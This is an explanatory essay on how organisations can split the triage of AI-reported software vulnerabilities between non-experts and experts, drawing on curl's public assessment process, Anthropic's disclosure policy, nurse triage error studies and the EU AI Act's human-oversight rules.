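Researchers have not yet measured how much worse non-experts are at judging severity than at checking that a problem exists, but an organisation with a queue of findings still has to divide the work. It can do so by the kind of evidence each question needs. Non-experts can handle questions that only require running a witness, looking up a fact or asking a colleague. Questions about what a flaw could do in untested conditions need someone who understands how the flaw works.

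| Question | Evidence needed | Who can supply it | When to pass it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the reported behaviour occur? | A run of the witness on the right version, and a control run | Non-expert | The witness fails, shows something else, or can't show this kind of problem (claims about intent, for example) |
| Is the behaviour a fault? | Documentation, or the makers' account of what they intended | Non-expert, then the makers | The documentation is silent or unclear |
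| How does it work, and what else could follow? | Analysis of the mechanism, and attempts to cause something worse | Expert | At once |
| How severe is it? | An answer and a reason for each part of the rating | Expert who hasn't seen the finder's rating | At once |
| Is it harmless? | A record of which worse outcomes someone looked for, and how | Expert | At once, even if everyone expects the answer to be yes |
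| Whom does it affect here? | Inventories, logs, exposure to outsiders | People who run or use the system | The answer depends on whether the flawed part ever runs |
| Which losses are acceptable? | The priorities of whoever would bear them | Managers, users, patients | The possible loss is larger than they have authority to accept |
| What should happen now? | The other answers and a written threshold | Non-expert | The case doesn't fit the threshold, or the fix itself is risky |

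In medicine, checking that a problem exists also takes an expert, because reading a scan or a biopsy requires training. Non-experts can do the task in the last row only if someone competent has supplied the answers it depends on. A manager can look up a deadline in CISA's table without understanding the flaw, but shouldn't decide whether attackers could gain total control.

Experts also need the non-experts' answers. Stenberg (2026) explains in *a CVE dispute* that curl's maintainers don't know how people use the software, so their ratings leave that out, and an affected user might rate the same flaw differently. A hospital that treats the maintainers' rating as final is therefore relying on a rating that doesn't account for how the hospital uses curl.

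A short covering note saves time when a finding goes to an expert. Stenberg asks people who report flaws to write the first paragraph themselves, explaining in a few sentences what the problem is and what harm it does. He treats this as a test of whether they understand the flaw. After running the witness, a non-expert can describe the problem and add where the organisation uses the software, but explaining the harm is the expert's job.

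### A queue of 200 findings

Suppose an AI system sends a company 200 findings. Assume that a non-expert takes 20 minutes to check that a problem exists, and that an expert takes two hours to review a finding's severity, whether or not the problem is real. These times are invented. The existence checks then take about 67 hours in total, and an expert who reviewed everything would need 400. If r is the share of findings that are real, and the expert reviews only those,

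expert hours saved = 400 × (1 − r).

| Share that are real | Real findings | Non-expert hours | Expert hours still needed | Expert hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 67 | 40 | 360 |
| 50% | 100 | 67 | 200 | 200 |
| 94% | 188 | 67 | 376 | 24 |

The last row is close to the confirmation rate on Anthropic's dashboard. At that rate, non-experts spend 67 hours to save experts 24, which makes sense only if an expert's hour costs at least 2.8 times as much as a non-expert's. If both cost the same, the checks lose money once more than five in six findings are real.

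Even these figures overstate the time the checks save, because an expert might notice within half an hour that a finding is false. The checks would then save 90 hours at 10% and six hours at 94%.

Mistakes in the checks also matter more as the finder improves. Suppose non-experts check 200 findings, wrongly rejecting 5% of the real ones and correctly rejecting 90% of the false ones. If 10% of the findings are real, they reject about 163, one of which is real. If 94% are real, they reject about 20, nine of which are real. A rejection is then nearly as likely to be the checker's mistake as the finder's, so the company should send those 20 to an expert instead of closing them. The expert then sees all 200 findings, and the checks save no expert time.

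The checks are still useful, because a witness that runs also helps whoever fixes the problem and can serve as a test afterwards. But as AI finders grow more accurate, existence checks remove fewer reports from the queue, and judging impact becomes the bottleneck. Non-experts can save more expert time by finding out which features the organisation uses. If they could show that half of the 188 real findings concern features the company never uses, they would save 188 expert hours, nearly eight times as many as the existence checks did. Someone has to confirm that the features are unused, though, because programs often run code that their owners don't know about.

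### Why low-rated findings still need a reader

An overloaded company may want to discard everything that the finder rates low or medium. If 150 of the 188 real findings have those ratings, this would save 300 of the 376 expert hours, but one of the 150 could be severe.

In the invented hospital example, patching the exposed records server at once instead of leaving it for a year saved about €100,000 on average. If an expert costs €100 an hour, a two-hour review costs €200, so reading the low-rated findings is worth the cost if more than one in 500 is that serious. On Anthropic's ledger, outside firms raised 9% of Claude's low and medium ratings to high or critical. The true rate is probably lower, and most of those flaws would not threaten a server full of patient records. But the share of findings that serious would have to be more than 40 times lower than 9% before it made sense for this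 hospital to discard low-rated findings unread.

An expert who reads only a random sample of the findings will miss most of the mistaken ratings. If one of the 150 findings is severe and the expert reads 15 of them, there is a 90% chance that the severe one goes unread. The company can still use the sample to estimate how often the finder's ratings are too low.

A better compromise is for an expert to look briefly at every finding. At ten minutes each, the 150 would take 25 hours. curl's experience suggests that rough sorting can be quick. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that over the last few years the team could quickly place more than 90% of submissions below high severity, though he doesn't say how often those verdicts were wrong. Non-experts can then help choose which findings get the full two hours, for instance by picking out those that affect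 machines open to the internet.

Judging a finder by its typical report would also be a mistake. The scanner that sent curl 45 mostly trivial findings in November had already found the HTTP/2 upload flaw, which Stenberg says was only the third high-severity flaw in curl since 2021. Ignoring the scanner because most of its findings were trivial would have blocked that report. A rule based on ratings might well have let it through, because it arrived separately in September with a full demonstration.

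### How curl assesses lesser flaws in public

curl's decision to handle low and medium severity flaws in public was a response to a shortage of expert time. In mid-October 2026 the project was getting about ten new reports a day, as Stenberg (2026) told readers of his weekly newsletter, and he spent most of that week sorting them.

*Scrutinize our assessments* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a process in which a maintainer labels each suspected vulnerability for assessment and anyone can comment. The maintainers then decide whether it is a vulnerability and how severe it is, and change the label to "none", "low" or "medium". They can reassess any verdict if someone makes a reasonable and convincing argument against it. People who aren't sure how severe a flaw is can still report it privately and ask.

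Outsiders can therefore supply evidence, review fixes and work out which versions are affected, while the maintainers still make the decision. Stenberg hopes that more people will share the work and spot faults in fixes before release, though he doesn't expect each report to take less work. Currently, researchers using AI start looking for gaps in curl's fixes as soon as the project announces them.

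Attackers can read the public reports too, which gives them slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users have the fix. The team accepts this for flaws below high severity. The arrangement therefore depends on the first rough rating, because a severe flaw cannot become secret again once it is posted. Stenberg considers that risk low because researchers rarely understate a problem, but automated tools sometimes do.

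The team considered dismissing all low-severity reports, but the international programme that numbers vulnerabilities has an appeals process, so somebody else could issue the official record instead. In one case, a researcher reported that curl might accept the wrong security certificate for a web address that began with a dot. The maintainers fixed the bug in December 2025 but thought an attack too unlikely to deserve an official record. The researcher appealed to MITRE in February 2026. MITRE asked the maintainers for their reasons three times, and each time they sent a link to the same public discussion. In June MITRE agreed with the maintainers.

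The appeal took more than four months and concerned only the label, since the fix was already in place. Stenberg argues that the label matters because every official record creates work for security teams around the world. The person who rates a flaw too high doesn't have to do that work, which is a reason to have someone other than the finder decide.

### When the finder and the maintainer disagree

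Anthropic's public record lists the ratings from Claude, the outside firm and the maintainer separately. If the firm later changes its rating, the record shows both the original and the new one, according to Anthropic (2026).

Readers can check that nobody has quietly altered the originals. While a finding is secret, Anthropic publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the finding's details, including any ratings from Claude and the firm. Changing any detail would produce a different hash. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches the one published earlier.

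Anthropic's policy of generally accepting the maintainer's rating has a fairly small practical effect. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to publish details after 30 days if the severity is high or critical and after 45 days otherwise, or earlier if there is a patch. A maintainer who lowers a rating from high to medium therefore delays publication by at most 15 days. If there is credible evidence that attackers are already using the flaw, the target is seven days regardless of the maintainer's view.

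If an overloaded maintainer has rated a flaw too low, this exception for active attacks limits the damage only after an attack has begun. Its advantage is that a non-expert can often look up whether attackers are exploiting a flaw, for instance in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws.

The expert may also be unavailable. curl's maintainers refused all vulnerability reports throughout July 2026 to recover from the workload. Anthropic's policy is to contact an outside coordinator if a maintainer hasn't answered within 15 days. An organisation that relies on one or two experts needs a similar plan.

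### Nurses who decide how urgent a case is

Health services have divided a similar judgement between more and less specialised staff for decades, and researchers have measured the errors. Triage nurses decide how urgently a patient needs care, usually by following written rules. Because they are trained professionals, their results can't show how well a manager without medical knowledge would do, but they are good evidence of how well less specialised staff do when they have written rules and can consult a doctor.

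Denmark has two kinds of telephone service for patients who need help outside office hours. General practitioners (GPs) answer the calls in one. In the other, most callers speak to a nurse, who has to use decision software and can transfer the call to a physician, while physicians from various specialties answer the rest. Graversen, Christensen and colleagues (2020), in *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage*, drew 1,294 recorded calls at random and had a panel of 24 physicians judge them:

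| Who handled the call | Not urgent enough | Too urgent | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPs | 7.3% | 4.3% | 2 min 57 s |
| Nurses with software | 3.7% | 9.1% | 4 min 44 s |
| Other physicians | 6.1% | 8.2% | 4 min 1 s |

Nurses and GPs made errors about equally often (12.8% and 11.6% of calls), but the nurses' errors were mostly overcautious. This may be due to the software, the longer calls, the nurses' training or the helpline's regular audits of their calls. The two services also cover different regions and pay their staff differently, so the study can't separate these explanations.

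Trauma care guidance favours rating severity too high over rating it too low. According to *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care*, the American College of Surgeons suggests that services can accept rating 5% of trauma patients too low and 25% to 35% too high. These limits reflect a judgement about how bad each error is, and an organisation could write down similar limits for its own findings without technical knowledge.

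A low overall error rate can hide serious misses, though. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) compared the urgency ratings nurses gave at 5.3 million emergency visits in California with the care the patients went on to need. The ratings were too low in only 3.3% of visits and too high in 28.9%. But they identified just 66% of critically ill patients, who were too few to have much effect on the overall rate. Some of the patients they missed may have become worse after the nurse saw them, so those ratings may have been right at the time.

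The same thing can happen in a queue of findings. If six of the 188 real findings are severe and two of those get low ratings, the company has underrated only 1% of its findings but has missed a third of the severe ones. It should measure the share of severe findings its process catches, as well as the overall error rate.

Published error rates are a poor guide to the error rate at any particular place. In the California study, the share of patients rated too low varied threefold between hospitals using the same rules. In *Nurses’ accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool*, Swiss nurses rated 59.6% of written cases correctly and 26.8% too low. *Effectiveness of Standardized Nurse-Led Triage Protocols in Improving Outcomes, Timeliness, and Accuracy*, a review of trauma care in poorer countries, found that nurses were about as accurate as physicians.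 In its examples, nurses in Sierra Leone classified 90% of cases correctly, while nurses' ratings in Pakistan had a sensitivity of 70%.

### What the EU requires of human overseers

The EU's AI Act will make human oversight a legal requirement for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. A scanner that looks for bugs in software would probably not count. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to supply the system in a form that lets overseers understand its abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system. The provider must help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

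Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't distinguish between judging whether an output is true and judging how much it matters. An overseer who can interpret a hiring model's score and overrule it may still be unable to judge how serious a reported bias is. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with suitable competence and training, but doesn't specify whether one person should have all the knowledge or several should share the work.

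Article 14 is most specific about systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police, border and asylum work. This is an existence check, because the two people must confirm that the match is correct but don't have to agree on what to do about it.

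None of this applies yet. The original date was 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The main reasons were that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the required authorities. By October 2026 only one of the standards had appeared, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Most systems already in use on those dates will be exempt until their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

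### Checking that the division works

An organisation can measure how often its own non-experts are wrong by having an expert recheck a random sample of their verdicts. In the queue where 10% of the findings were real, the non-experts rejected 163. Suppose an expert rechecks 30 of these and agrees that all are false. The company can then be 95% confident that the non-experts wrongly rejected no more than 14. Rechecking 60 without finding a mistake would lower that limit to six. At 20 minutes per finding, an expert would need 20 hours to recheck 60, compared with the 360 hours that the checks saved.

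The expert should not know who reached each verdict. Graversen's team covered identifying details in the recordings with beeps, but the physicians on the panel still tended to favour calls handled by people with their own background. Nurses could not benefit from this bias because the panel included no nurses, and the researchers adjusted their error estimates to account for it. A company can reduce the problem by mixing some of the experts' own verdicts into the sample and having a different expert review them.

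Routine feedback can take even less effort. At the Brazilian hospital in *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index*, physicians entered their own urgency score at the end of each visit, when they knew what the patient had needed. Judged by those scores, 17% of the 96,071 initial scores were wrong. Whoever fixes a software flaw could also record a final severity rating when closing the report. That rating would still be an opinion, though, whereas hospital staff soon learn which patients were critically ill.

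Verdicts also need written reasons. curl promises to explain every rejection, and it publishes all reports once the team has dealt with them. This made the MITRE appeal easy to answer. Written reasons also let users see which assumptions a verdict depends on, so they can object if those assumptions don't hold for them.

Some events should automatically reopen a verdict, including evidence of attacks, a demonstration that the flaw can do more damage, a change in the surrounding code, and the discovery of a second flaw that supplies a missing condition for exploiting the first. Non-experts can watch for evidence of attacks and for changes in how their own organisation works, provided the record includes the facts behind the verdict. For example, a company might have delayed the fix for the HTTP/2 flaw because its software never uploaded files to servers that outsiders control. If the company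 recorded that reason, a manager who later approves such uploads can find the old verdict and send it back to the expert.
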